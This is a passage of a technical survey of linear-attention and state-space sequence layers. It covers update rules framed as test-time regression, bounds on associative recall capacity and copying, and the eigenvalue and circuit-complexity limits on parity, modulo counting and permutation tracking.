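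In models with 166 million to 1.34 billion parameters, Muir's perplexity was 1.8 to 2.0 percent lower than that of Gated DeltaNet-2. Most of this gain came from using fewer parameters to compute the gates, especially the erase gate, and more for wider feedforward layers. Gangavarapu and colleagues made this change because they found that the state is much less sensitive to erasing than to writing. The new read mainly improved recall. With a fixed set of row weights, the largest Muir model found a passkey almost every time in texts of up to a million tokens, while Gated DeltaNet-2 failed beyond 4,000 to 8,000 tokens.

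This finding may be compatible with the ablation in which the erase gate mattered more than the write gate, although the two seem to conflict. Averaging the write gate does little harm if the value vector can compensate, even when the state is very sensitive to what the layer writes. An erase gate can also be useful without needing many parameters.

### The rules as approximate least squares

The delta rule reduces the error for the current pair only. Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, start from the matrix that would best serve all pairs so far, which minimises

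$$\sum_{i \le t} c_i\, \|v_i - S^T k_i\|^2$$

where $c_i$ is the weight of pair $i$. This is linear regression with the keys as inputs and the values as targets. The name "test-time" refers to when it happens: the layer fits a new matrix to each text as it reads, while the learned weights of the model stay fixed.

If all weights are equal and the keys span all $d_k$ dimensions, the solution is

$$S = (K^T K)^{-1} K^T V$$

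The factor $K^T V$ is the state of linear attention. Linear attention leaves out $(K^T K)^{-1}$, which corrects for overlaps between keys, so it is an optimal linear memory only if the keys are at right angles and have length 1. Layers with decay leave out the corresponding factor from a regression that gives older pairs less weight.

The delta rule also avoids the matrix inverse, by taking one gradient step per token. Gated DeltaNet takes the same kind of step but adds a penalty on the size of $S$ to the error, and the gradient of this penalty shrinks the state. Wang and colleagues show that Gated DeltaNet's usual update is equivalent to this penalized step after rescaling the write strength and the value. In the penalized form, the amount of decay depends on the write strength, and they suggest that separating decay from write strength might improve the model.

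Softmax attention also fits this scheme. Its output is the vector that minimizes the weighted sum of squared distances to the stored values, where each weight is the exponential of that value's score. Because the scores depend on the query, the layer makes a separate fit for every query.

For the three-pair example, the table compares what each rule returns. The last column adds up the squared errors for all three keys.

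| Update | $k_1$ returns | $k_2$ returns | $k_3$ returns | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | (1, 2) | (3, 0) | (5, 5) | 0 |
| Addition | (4, 5) | (7, 4) | (8, 6.2) | 60.4 |
| Decay of 0.5, then addition | (3.5, 4) | (5.5, 4) | (6.5, 5.6) | 35.1 |
| Delta rule, strength 1 | (2.2, 4.28) | (4.6, 3.04) | (5, 5) | 18.4 |
| Least squares | (1.6, 3.14) | (3.8, 1.52) | (4, 3.1) | 9.2 |

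The least-squares solution spreads the unavoidable error over all three pairs. In this case the delta rule would have reached it with a strength of 0.5, but that depends on the first two keys being at right angles and having been written once each. In general no single strength gives the exact solution.

Fitting the whole past exactly can also be a drawback when the data change. Wang and colleagues tested several layers with no trained parameters on an artificial 256-step sequence with correlated key entries, whose behaviour changed after the first quarter. Plain linear attention predicted the next step worst. Exact regression with equal weights also had high error after the change, because it could not discount the old data. Softmax attention adapted quickly because the later keys were unlike the earlier ones.

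### Solving the regression at every read

Peng, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, in *Gated KalmaNet*, combine forgetting with a nearly exact solution. Their layer minimises a weighted squared error over the whole past plus a penalty $\lambda_t\|S\|^2$, which statisticians call ridge regression. It keeps two matrices:

$$H_t = a_t H_{t-1} + k_t k_t^T, \qquad U_t = a_t U_{t-1} + k_t v_t^T$$

$$o_t = U_t^T \left(H_t + \lambda_t I\right)^{-1} q_t$$

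$U_t$ is the additive state with a decay, and $H_t$ records which directions the keys have used. The correction happens during the read, and the writes stay uncorrected. In the example, without decay or penalty, the inverse turns the query $k_3$ into $(0.3, 0.4)$, and reading the additive state with that vector gives the least-squares answer $(4, 3.1)$.

Unlike the delta rule, exact regression accounts for how much evidence supports each stored value. Suppose $(k_1, v_1)$ had arrived nine times before $k_3$, instead of once. The delta-rule state would be the same as before, so a write at strength 1 would again change the answer for $k_1$ from $(1, 2)$ to $(2.2, 4.28)$. Exact regression would change it only to $(1.08, 2.15)$ and make most of the correction in the second row, where it has seen fewer keys.

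The second matrix doubles the state if $d_k = d_v$. An exact solution would also take $O(d_k^3)$ operations per token, so the layer approximates it by Chebyshev iteration, a form of gradient descent with momentum that takes only $O(d_k^2)$ operations per round. In the 16-bit format common in training, rounding errors are about 0.007, and a poorly conditioned $H_t$ can magnify them several hundred times. Peng and colleagues prevent this by making $\lambda_t$ proportional to the size of $H_t$, so the layer solves a more heavily penalised problem than pure least squares.

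The models have 2.8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens. The average covers ten tasks, including the two extraction tasks in the other columns. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Average | Extraction from documents (FDA) | Extraction from web pages (SWDE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention | 47.55 | 2.81 | 20.43 |
| DeltaNet | 51.29 | 11.80 | 46.08 |
| Mamba-2 | 55.94 | 7.71 | 41.13 |
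| Gated DeltaNet | 57.00 | 8.26 | 44.28 |
| Gated KalmaNet | 58.89 | 12.89 | 50.95 |
| Transformer | 63.92 | 58.53 | 72.28 |

The better fit clearly helps with extraction but closes little of the gap to the transformer. DeltaNet, which has no decay, came within about one point of Gated KalmaNet on FDA.

After further training on texts of 128,000 tokens, Gated KalmaNet scored at least 10 percent higher, in relative terms, than the other recurrent models at answering questions from long documents. On artificial recall tests, it kept up with them only at 4,000 tokens and fell behind on longer texts. Peng and colleagues suggest that a model trained on natural text cannot identify which random words or numbers to retain. When small models were trained on artificial recall itself, Gated KalmaNet did better than all the other recurrent layers, which is consistent with this explanation.

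### Several matrices instead of one

Even the best fit leaves a total error of 9.2 in the three-pair example, because a single matrix applies the same linear map to every query. Two matrices could store all three pairs exactly, with $k_1$ and $k_2$ in one and $k_3$ in the other, provided the layer reads from the right one for each query.

*Switching Linear Attention* builds on this idea by keeping $J$ matrices in each head. For every entry of a new value, the layer checks how well each matrix predicts it from the key. It then applies a delta-rule correction to every matrix, scaled by shares that add up to 1. A matrix gets a larger share if it already predicts the entry well or if the current token gives it more weight. To read, the layer combines the matrices' outputs with weights computed from the current token, separately for each entry. The result is close to a piecewise linear function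 of the query, which can approximate curved functions such as softmax attention. One variant also carries the choice of matrix over from one token to the next.

Carrying choices over helps when contexts conflict. In one test, the same 32 keys have different values in each of four contexts, and a single token indicates which context applies. The variant with carried-over choices was nearly perfect with a state of 4,096 entries. The other recurrent layers needed larger states, and most of them then came close to solving the task.

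The gain in language models is much smaller. With 374 million parameters, 15 billion training tokens and equal state sizes, the best version averaged 20.6 percent on six retrieval tasks, compared with 20.3 for KDA, 19.2 for Gated DeltaNet and 17.3 for DeltaNet. A transformer averaged 28.3 percent. On commonsense tasks, KDA scored 46.6 percent and the best version scored 45.4.

Unlike the earlier update rules, this one is not linear in the state, because the shares depend on the old state's errors. The current implementation processes training tokens one at a time. Training takes about twice as long as for Gated DeltaNet, and generation is 1.25 to 1.5 times slower.

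## How many associations a fixed-size state can hold

Better update rules reduce interference, but no rule can make a finite state hold an unlimited number of pairs. The standard test of how many it holds is multi-query associative recall (MQAR), which Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced in *Zoology* (2023). In the standard version, a list of random pairs with different keys comes first, and some of the keys then return as queries among filler tokens (shown here as dots):

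red 4 blue 9 green 1 · · blue · red

The right answers are 9 at the second "blue" and 4 at the second "red". The model cannot learn these pairs in training, because they change from text to text. Any key could return, so the model has to keep all the pairs. Below, $n$ is the number of pairs, and $S$ without a subscript is the state size.

### The counting bound

Suppose each entry takes up $b$ bits. The state then has at most $2^{Sb}$ different values. For $n$ given keys and $V$ possible values per key, a text can contain any of $V^n$ lists of values. If $2^{Sb}$ is smaller than $V^n$, at least two of these lists lead to the same state. From that point on, the model gives the same answers after both texts. But the lists differ for at least one key, so the model must get that key wrong after one of the texts. Perfect recall therefore requires

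$$Sb \ge n \log_2 V$$

For example, two keys with four possible values each allow 16 key-value lists, which take 4 bits to tell apart. A 3-bit memory has only 8 states, so some lists must share a state.

The argument holds no matter how the model updates its state, so it applies to LSTMs, Mamba and the delta rule. The count includes only the values because the query supplies the key.

A model that may make some mistakes needs slightly less. Zhou (2026), in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, shows that if the answer to each query is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$, then

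$$Sb \ge n\left((1-\varepsilon)\log_2 V - 1\right)$$

With 4,096 possible values and a 10 percent error rate, the requirement falls from 12 bits per pair to 9.8. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar bound but subtracts the 1 once rather than once per pair. Its proof treats the probability that one answer is correct as the probability that all $n$ are. This slip does not affect how the bound grows with $n$ and $V$.

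Counting also limits copying. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved that a model with a fixed-size state copies a random text of $n$ tokens without any error with a probability of at most

$$\frac{2^{Sb}}{V^n}$$

where $V$ is now the number of different tokens. Once the model has read the text, its state determines everything it writes, so it can produce at most $2^{Sb}$ different copies, while $V^n$ texts are equally likely. If the state is 10 bits too small, the model copies at most one text in 1,024 perfectly. Jelassi and colleagues also proved that a two-layer transformer can copy texts whose length grows exponentially with the transformer's size. Its cache keeps every token, so it only has to find its place by matching the last few tokens.

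Language models can often solve harder problems by first writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. In *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024) proved that if a recurrent model's memory grows more slowly than the text, the model fails at associative recall on long enough texts, however many steps it writes. The model computes each step from its state, so the steps cannot recover anything the state has lost. The same limit affects tasks that do not look like lookup, such as deciding whether a list of edges describes a tree. Wen and colleagues also showed that recurrent models with chain of thought can solve every problem solvable in polynomial time if they can look back at the text through one added attention layer or a search tool.

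### A trade-off between memory and recall

Zhou presents the counting bound as part of an "impossibility triangle", according to which a model can have at most two of these properties: a fixed amount of computation per token, a fixed-size state, and the ability to recall a number of key-value pairs proportional to the length of the text. Zhou classifies 52 architectures on this basis.

The proof, however, establishes a trade-off between only two of the properties, a fixed-size state and proportional recall. It compares the number of bits in the state with the number of bits in the values, so a model with a fixed-size state can't have proportional recall however much it computes per token. Low computation per token is also compatible with recall. One of Zhou's own examples, a hash table, stores and finds each pair in constant time while its memory grows.

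A true triangle would require a slow model with a fixed-size state and full recall. Zhou's example keeps a short summary as its state and rereads the entire input for every query. Its state has a fixed size only if the stored input does not count as state. But Zhou's definition requires a model to answer from its state alone, and the paper later counts an external database as state, so the example's state grows with the input. Rereading does trade time for working memory in practice, but that is a different result from the theorem.

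Zhou also trained small two-layer models on a vocabulary of 32 tokens. All of them stayed below the bound, but this is a weak test because the fixed-size models used less than 0.1 percent of the capacity the bound allows. With 2,048 state entries, gated linear attention recalled 4 pairs in texts of 64 tokens with at least 90 percent accuracy. Other experiments show that a state of this size can hold many more pairs.

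### The recall circuit in Mamba

Koren and colleagues looked for the procedure Mamba uses to solve MQAR. They removed the gates, decay, nonlinear functions and normalisation, which left plain linear attention preceded by a convolution over two tokens. They found that this simpler layer could still do the task.

Each token in this layer has an embedding, a vector of $D$ numbers. The convolution gives each position access to the previous token, so the layer can store the vector of "9" under an $N$-entry key computed from "blue". When "blue" appears again, the layer reads out the vector of "9" plus interference. The model then compares this result with the embeddings of all tokens and picks the token with the highest score.

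If each token had its own coordinate, with $N = D = V$, all keys would be at right angles to each other and recall would be perfect. The state would be a table with one row per possible key and one column per possible value, with a 1 for every stored pair. For a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, that table has 67 million entries. The table can be much smaller if small overlaps are acceptable, because the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that $V$ directions then fit into a number of dimensions proportional to $\log V$.

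Koren and colleagues therefore interpret the state as a hash table, a data structure that converts each key into a short code and uses the code to find the value. The comparison is imperfect because an ordinary hash table puts each key-value pair in its own slot, while this layer spreads each pair over the whole matrix, where it overlaps slightly with every other pair.

Two kinds of evidence suggest that trained models use this circuit. First, in a trained linear model, the learned matrices together compare the current token with the delayed half of each stored pair and output the other half, while the weights for all other combinations are close to zero. Second, projecting a trained state, which looks like random numbers, back onto the vocabulary gives a table with large entries at the pairs in the text.

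A block with only the recurrence and a convolution over two tokens recalls almost perfectly. It fails completely without the convolution, because a single layer then has the pairing problem again.

### From overlaps to a probability of recall

The circuit leads to a formula for how often recall succeeds. Scale all codes to length 1, so that the correct value gets a score of 1 plus noise, while every other token's score is only noise. Each stored pair adds noise equal to the overlap between its key and the query, multiplied by the overlap between its value and the token being scored. The overlap of two random directions has variance $1/N$ for keys and $1/D$ for values, so the product has variance $1/(ND)$. With $n$ pairs, the noise in each score has variance

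$$\sigma^2 = \frac{n}{ND}$$

Among $V$ noisy scores, the highest is typically about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln V}$. The correct value wins if its own score is higher. This gives

$$P(\text{recall}) \approx \Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{n}} - \sqrt{2 \ln V}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a normally distributed number with mean 0 and variance 1 is below $x$. Here $V$ is the whole vocabulary, including the keys.

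Half the queries succeed when the two square roots are equal, which happens when $ND = 2n \ln V$. For $V = 8{,}192$, that means $ND \approx 18n$, or about 18 entries per pair. The table shows the formula's results for $ND = 1{,}024$ and this vocabulary.

| Pairs in the text | Entries per pair | Queries answered correctly (%) | Pairs recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 100 | 16 |
| 32 | 32 | 92 | 29 |
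| 41 | 25 | 77 | 32 |
| 57 | 18 | 50 | 28 |
| 128 | 8 | 8 | 10 |

As the state receives more pairs, the share of correct answers falls smoothly, with no sharp limit. Beyond about 41 pairs, the total number recalled falls too.

This capacity is far larger than the limit of $d_k$ pairs for exact retrieval. With $N = D = 128$, interference makes some reads inexact from the 129th pair on, but the formula predicts that half the queries still succeed at about 910 pairs. At that point the interference vector is typically 2.7 times as long as the value vector. The model can still find the right token because the interference is spread over 128 directions, and only its component along a token's embedding affects that token's score.

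Koren and colleagues also derive a worst-case guarantee, which assumes that all the noise terms add up instead of partly cancelling. It is much too strict to be useful here, because for 100 pairs and a vocabulary of 8,192 it requires $N$ and $D$ to be about 17,600 each, more than the uncompressed table needs. The average-case formula gives 99 percent recall when the product $ND$ is about 4,300.

Random codes alone would store only half as many pairs as the formula predicts, because the layer also stores links between neighboring pairs. In "red 4 blue 9", it stores "blue" under the key of "4", so a list of $n$ pairs leads to almost $2n$ writes. Trained models avoid this extra noise by making the codes for keys orthogonal to the codes for values, so that a query for "blue" does not overlap with "4". Koren and colleagues fill the rest of the text with random tokens, some of which happen to form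 new key-value pairs. Averaged over all queries, this raises the noise by about a quarter and moves the halfway point from 18 to 22.5 entries per pair.

Koren and colleagues tested the formula by training models with many combinations of $N$ and $D$. They took the best of several runs for each combination, so the test measures what the layer can hold rather than how reliably training finds it. The results followed the predicted curve closely. The formula predicted the effect of vocabulary size less well. In larger tests with 1,000 to 50,000 different tokens, accuracy fell 1.18 to 1.56 times as steeply as predicted, measured on the scale of the normal distribution. The complete Mamba, with its gates and nonlinear functions, fits the same curve if the noise from stored pairs is halved, but this factor was fitted to the data and the theory does not explain it.

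### More layers, more heads

Adding layers has the same effect as enlarging the state. Koren and colleagues show that each layer can run its own copy of the circuit and add its result to the vector it passes on. The correct values add up, while the noise partly cancels because each layer uses different key codes. A simplified model with $\Lambda$ layers recalls as well as one layer with $\Lambda N$ entries per key. In one experiment, models with one, two, three and four layers, all with $\Lambda N = 12$, reached about 38 percent accuracy.

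How multiple heads affect recall depends on what they share. In Mamba-2, all heads share the same keys and queries, and each has its own part of the value. Unless their decays differ, the heads' states placed side by side are exactly the state of a single large head, so recall stays the same. Sharing the value between heads lowers recall, because the layer then has to compress it into fewer entries. Recall was better than with a single head only when each head had its own queries, keys and values, which requires more trainable parameters. Dao and Gu had found that sharing values in language models also gave higher perplexity than sharing keys and queries.

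### What a single layer can learn to hold

The theory concerns a simplified Mamba. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured the capacity of six linear-attention layers, including plain linear attention, DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). All six layers used the same surrounding block, which included a convolution over four tokens.

With a state of 1,024 entries and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, half of them keys and half values, the number of recalled pairs approached 32. Plain linear attention and DeltaNet did best. The layers with decay learned more slowly but gradually approached the same level. For plain linear attention and DeltaNet, the ratio of recalled pairs to state entries was the same with states of 256 and 4,096 entries, so their capacity was about $S/32$ pairs for a state of $S$ entries. With a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens,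 plain linear attention recalled about $S/36$ pairs.

Lindqvist and Orvieto then kept the state size fixed and trained models with 0.27 to 4.4 million parameters, 1 to 16 heads, and keys from a quarter to four times as long as the values. Most models still recalled about $S/32$ pairs. The main exceptions were narrow models with the largest state and some models with few heads and very unequal key and value lengths.

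The noise calculation explains why the layout matters so little. With $h$ heads, each head supplies on average $1/h$ of the correct value's score, and the heads' noise is independent. The total variance is

$$h \cdot \frac{1}{h^2 d_k d_v}\cdot n = \frac{n}{h\, d_k d_v} = \frac{n}{S}$$

which depends only on the total number of entries. The formula of Koren and colleagues therefore applies with $S$ in place of $ND$. (In their own simplified layer, the state has $2ND$ entries, because it also stores the delayed copy of each token, which the output never uses. Lindqvist and Orvieto's layers compute keys and values separately and don't waste this half.)

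The formula predicts that, however many pairs are stored, at most $S/32$ are recalled with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and at most $S/36$ with one of 32,768. These limits match the measured ratios, but partly by luck. Most of the models in the comparison of layouts had to store $S/16$ pairs and recalled about half of them, whereas the formula predicts 40 percent.

Lindqvist and Orvieto also tested a layer of the size they use in language models, with 8 heads, $d_k = d_v = 128$ and 131,072 entries in total. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the measured ratio predicts a capacity of about 3,600 pairs. They gradually increased the number of pairs during training, up to 4,096 in a text of about 16,000 tokens. DeltaNet recalled 3,442 of these (84 percent), and plain linear attention recalled 3,018 (74 percent). The formula gives about 3,540.

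The delta rule increases the number of recalled pairs by only 14 percent. In MQAR each key receives a single value, so there are no old values to overwrite. With thousands of keys in heads of 128 dimensions, correcting one pair always disturbs others.

### Copying, and the cost of decay

Copying random tokens uses the state in much the same way, except that the source contains no separate keys. Lindqvist and Orvieto had the layers read a random text and then reproduce it. At each position, the layer received the correct preceding tokens, so one mistake did not affect the rest of the copy. They also froze the state during reproduction, so the test measured only what the state contained at the end of the source.

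In small models with 4,096 different tokens, the number of correctly copied tokens was about $S/30$, again matching the formula's maximum. All six layers came within about 6 percent of plain linear attention, but they retained different parts of the text. DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and KDA copied the last 16 tokens 1.41 times as accurately as the first 16. Plain linear attention and gated linear attention with a decay per row copied the last 16 tokens 0.88 times as accurately as the first 16.

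Larger differences appeared when a single layer with 131,072 entries had to copy 4,096 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000.

| Layer | Decay | Accuracy (%) | Tokens copied correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain linear attention | none | 91.4 | 3,743 |
| DeltaNet | none | 90.4 | 3,701 |
| Gated DeltaNet | one per head | 88.0 | 3,605 |
| Gated linear attention | one per head | 83.7 | 3,428 |
| Gated linear attention | one per row | 66.8 | 2,738 |
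| Kimi Delta Attention | one per row | 48.5 | 1,988 |

The two layers with a separate decay for every row did worst, although all the states have the same size. To copy the whole text, a layer has to turn forgetting off almost completely. After 4,096 tokens, a decay of 0.999 leaves less than 2 percent of the first token's contribution, while a decay of 0.9999 leaves 66 percent. Lindqvist and Orvieto found that the layers with a decay per row failed to learn values close enough to 1 in a substantial fraction of rows, so they kept erasing content they needed.

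This is a failure of training, not capacity, because KDA with all its decays set to 1 is DeltaNet. Decay per row may still be a good choice for language models, where forgetting is often useful. Copying random text is unusual because every token is equally important and none becomes outdated.

Natural text was easier to copy than random tokens, but not because the models had learned to predict text well. Without an earlier copy to draw on, two of the models trained to copy text predicted only 8.1 and 11.9 percent of tokens correctly, compared with 21.4 and 25.7 percent for models trained on language.

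### Far below the bit limit

These layers hold far fewer pairs than the counting bound allows. At $S/32$, a layer uses 32 entries for each recalled value. At 16 bits per entry, that is 512 bits to store one of 4,096 possible values, which takes only 12 bits, so the layer uses 2.3 percent of the available bits. For the large layer with 131,072 entries, the counting bound would allow about 150,000 pairs, not 3,442, and the copying theorem would allow a perfect copy of about 140,000 tokens.

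The measured capacity nevertheless grows in the same way as the bound, in proportion to the state size and inversely to the logarithm of the vocabulary. What differs is the constant. According to the formula, half the queries succeed when the stored values amount to

$$n \log_2 V = \frac{S}{2 \ln 2} \approx 0.72\,S$$

bits. Since only half of them come back correctly, the layer returns about 0.36 bits per entry. The precision $b$ does not appear in this expression at all. More bits per entry would only record the interference more precisely.

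The loss occurs because the layer adds all the pairs into the same entries and then answers each query with one linear read, which treats the other pairs as random noise. A program given all the keys could generally recover more by searching for the combination of values that best fits the entire state. A dictionary with one slot per pair would also come much closer to the bound, and Zhou notes that it reaches the bound up to a constant factor.

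This also helps explain why carefully rounded 8-bit states could match 32-bit ones in the experiments with Qwen3.5-9B.

### When precision is unlimited

The counting argument fails if the entries are real numbers with unlimited precision. A single number such as 0.491… can then hold a list of any length, one value per digit. Multiplying by 100, discarding the whole part, and taking the first digit of what remains gives the third digit. Discarding the whole part is a nonlinear operation that the read $S_t^T q_t$ cannot perform. So a limit on the number of associations could still apply to particular kinds of layers, even though it does not apply to all recurrences.

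Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, prove limits of this kind. In their task, a model receives one of $R$ keys at each step, together with a random vector. All the keys appear once in random order, then again in a new order, and so on. When a key returns, the model must predict the dot product of an unknown weight vector and the vector that accompanied that key last time, plus noise. The weights stay the same throughout the sequence, so the model has to estimate them from earlier answers as well as look up the right vector.

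Arda and colleagues measure regret, the total squared error beyond that of the best possible predictor. If regret grows in proportion to the length of the text, the model never stops making avoidable errors. The keys are short codes whose length grows only as $\log R$, and any two have an overlap below 1/3. The results below are for a fixed number of layers.

| Layer | What it needs for regret to grow more slowly than the text |
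|---|---|
| Linear attention | impossible at any width |
| State space model with gates that are linear in the token | impossible at any width |
| State space model with sigmoid gates in its first layer | at least about $R/\log R$ state entries; about $R$ are enough |
| Softmax attention | a width of about $\log R$ |

Linear attention fails at any width because its inputs are short codes. A linear function of a 20-entry code, plus a constant, can produce at most 21 independent patterns of scores over the keys, even if there are a million keys. Making the query and key vectors longer adds no independent patterns. Additional layers multiply these functions into polynomials of higher degree, but for a fixed number of layers, the number of independent polynomials grows only as a power of $\log R$. As $R$ grows, the keys eventually far outnumber the patterns available to separate them.

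This is compatible with the thousands of pairs that Lindqvist and Orvieto's layers recalled. Their models learn an embedding for every token, which can have enough dimensions to give different tokens nearly perpendicular keys. They also apply a nonlinear function before using the keys. In MQAR, the answer is one of a limited number of tokens, so the model can answer correctly despite considerable interference as long as the right token has the highest score. In the task of Arda and colleagues, the answer is a continuous number, so any interference adds directly to the error.

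The sigmoid gates solve the problem by letting the model store the vectors for different keys in separate entries. A sigmoid can stay near 1 for most keys and drop sharply for one, so the model can replace one entry without changing the others. The lower bound of about $R/\log R$ entries applies even if every entry is an exact real number. This is the closest result to the counting bound that doesn't assume limited precision, but it covers only this family of gates, with fixed transitions in the later layers.

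Softmax attention has an exponential advantage in width but not in memory. It can use such short vectors because it caches earlier tokens and selects among them. A key can reappear after as many as $2R-1$ steps, so the cache must also grow in proportion to $R$.

Practical two-layer models showed the same pattern on a related task, predicting rewards that arrive after a delay. Arda and colleagues scored each model from 0, for ignoring the text, to 1, for the best possible predictor. With 32 keys, a transformer without softmax scored far below 1, even though it kept its nonlinear feedforward layers. The researchers then looked for the smallest total width over all heads that gave a score of 0.8. As the number of keys rose from 8 to 128, this width stayed between 10 and 24 for the ordinary transformer but increased rapidly for Mamba-2.

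## Which step-by-step computations a linear recurrence can follow

Models with large states can fail at tasks that need almost no memory. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Tracking it takes a single bit of memory, which flips at each 1 and stays the same at each 0. Yet the standard Mamba does no better than guessing on strings longer than those it was trained on. A larger state would not help, because the limitation comes from the form of the state transition.

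Parity is the simplest case of state tracking, which means working out the current state of something from a sequence of changes to it.

### Parity needs a change of sign

A state with one entry can solve parity with the recurrence $h_t = a(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + b(x_t)$. At a 0 the layer uses $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so the state stays the same. At a 1 it uses $a = -1$ and $b = 1$, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. With $h_0 = 0$, the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 give the states 1, 1, 0, 1.

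Decays between 0 and 1 cannot take the required value of −1. On a string of 1s, $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$ give the states 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2. In exact arithmetic these states all differ, but in the BF16 number format, which keeps eight significant bits, the state is exactly 2 from the ninth 1 onwards. From then on, no readout can distinguish an odd number of 1s from an even number. With $a = 1$ the state counts the 1s, but in BF16 the count stops at 256 because 257 rounds to 256. The readout would also have to compute the count's parity, which changes with every additional 1 and is hard to learn.

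Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) proved in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* that this problem is general. An eigenvalue of a matrix is a number $\lambda$ such that the matrix multiplies some nonzero vector by $\lambda$. The eigenvalues of a diagonal matrix are its diagonal entries. They showed that a linear recurrent model with any finite number of layers can solve parity at every length only if some transition in some layer has an eigenvalue that is negative or not real. Sarrof and colleagues had already shown this for diagonal transitions. The newer theorem also covers DeltaNet with write strengths between 0 and 1.

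The theorem assumes finite precision, meaning that all numbers come from one finite set that does not grow with the length of the text. It also simplifies rounding by letting the model multiply transitions exactly before rounding the results. The readout can be any function.

The proof uses a string of 1s, so the first layer applies the same transition $A$ at every step. Each entry of $A^k$ is a sum of terms of the form $\lambda^k$ times a polynomial in $k$, where $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of $A$. If every $\lambda$ is real and nonnegative, one term eventually dominates, and the entry either converges or leaves the range of the number format. The rounded state therefore stops changing while the parity keeps alternating. The next layer then receives a constant input, so the same argument applies to it, and adding layers does not help.

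Models with nonnegative decays can still follow many other changes. *Yggdrasil* (2026) cites a result by Sarrof and colleagues that, at finite precision, these models recognise exactly the star-free languages, which are roughly the patterns that a finite memory can recognise without counting in cycles. One example is tracking whether a lamp with separate "on" and "off" buttons is lit. At each press, the layer can erase the old state with a decay of 0 and write the new one, whatever the old state was.

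The sign change must also depend on the token, because a fixed transition of −1 would flip the state at every 0 as well as at every 1. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) identifies both properties as requirements.

### Counting in threes

Counting modulo 3 requires more than negative eigenvalues, because the state has to cycle through three values. On a string of 1s, a state whose transition has only real eigenvalues eventually settles or alternates between two values. Grazzi and colleagues proved that, unless $m$ is a power of two, counting modulo $m$ requires a non-real eigenvalue, either in a single transition or, in deeper layers, in a product of several transitions. Powers of two are exceptions because layers can act as the digits of a binary counter. The first layer flips at every 1, and the second flips whenever the first returns to 0.

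A rotation has the required eigenvalues. If each 1 rotates a pair of state entries by 120 degrees, the pair returns to its starting position after three 1s. A rotation by 180 degrees multiplies both entries by −1, which solves parity. Mamba-3 can learn such rotations because it computes the angle from the token. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) tested rotations whose angle does not depend on the token. The table gives accuracy in percent, scaled so that guessing scores about 0.

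| Model | Parity | Counting modulo 3 | Arithmetic without brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 3.91 | 0.04 | 36.76 |
| Mamba-3 without rotation | 3.03 | 0.78 | 48.95 |
| Mamba-3 with a fixed rotation | 4.05 | 0.85 | 25.49 |
| Mamba-3 | 100.0 | 95.26 | 95.68 |

A fixed rotation does not help with parity or counting. RetNet also has a fixed rotation in its position encoding, which Lahoti and colleagues describe as a constant complex phase added to its constant decay.

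### Permutations and the depth of circuits

The order of the changes matters when tracking shuffled objects, but not when computing parity or counting. For example, swapping the first two of three cups and then the last two gives a different arrangement from doing the same swaps in reverse order. Although 7 bits are enough to record which of 120 possible orders five objects are in, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) argue in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that S4 and Mamba cannot track five objects through arbitrarily many shuffles.

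The 2024 argument by Merrill and colleagues compares two classes of problems, TC0 and NC1. TC0 contains the problems that circuits of one fixed depth can solve at every input length $n$, with a gate count that grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$. These gates may take any number of inputs, and some test whether at least $k$ of their inputs are 1. In NC1, each gate takes two inputs, but the depth may grow as $\log n$. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. At the time, most theorists believed that NC1 was strictly larger, but nobody had proved it.

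Mamba is in TC0 because its state is a sum of past writes, each multiplied by all the transitions since. TC0 circuits have fixed depth and can add or multiply $n$ numbers. Mamba's transitions are diagonal matrices, so multiplying them takes only a separate product of numbers for each diagonal entry. S4 needs only powers of one matrix, which are also in TC0. Stacking a fixed number of layers keeps the total depth fixed. Transformers are in TC0 too, by an earlier result, so by this measure the recurrence gives S4 and Mamba no advantage over them.

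Merrill and colleagues extend the proof to transitions that can all be made diagonal by the same change of coordinates. The same reasoning should cover Mamba-3, because its rotations always act on the same pairs of entries, so a circuit only has to add up the angles.

Products of general matrices are harder because their order matters. Barrington proved in 1989 that tracking permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1, so a fixed-depth circuit for this task would yield one for every problem in the class. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no S4 or Mamba model with a fixed number of layers can track these permutations for sequences of every length. This obstacle does not arise with four objects, because their permutations break down into a few stages in which order doesn't matter.

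The circuit argument is separate from the parity theorem. It holds even when the number of digits grows as $\log n$, and it doesn't rule out solving parity, which is in TC0 because a circuit can count the 1s. Allowing decays between −1 and 1 lets Mamba solve parity, but its transitions remain diagonal, so it is still in TC0.

Tracking five objects can be part of more familiar tasks, such as following a program that swaps the contents of variables or a story in which people trade coins. Merrill and colleagues show that chess positions can also encode the problem if the text gives each move only by its starting and target squares. In their construction, twelve moves exchange two pieces. However, one existing test of tracking objects in stories uses a format that makes the task easier.

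These limits apply to a single pass over the text with a fixed number of layers. An earlier claim that SSMs can simulate any recurrent network assumed infinitely many layers. A model that writes down the current order after every swap has an easier task, because each new order depends only on the previous one and the next swap.

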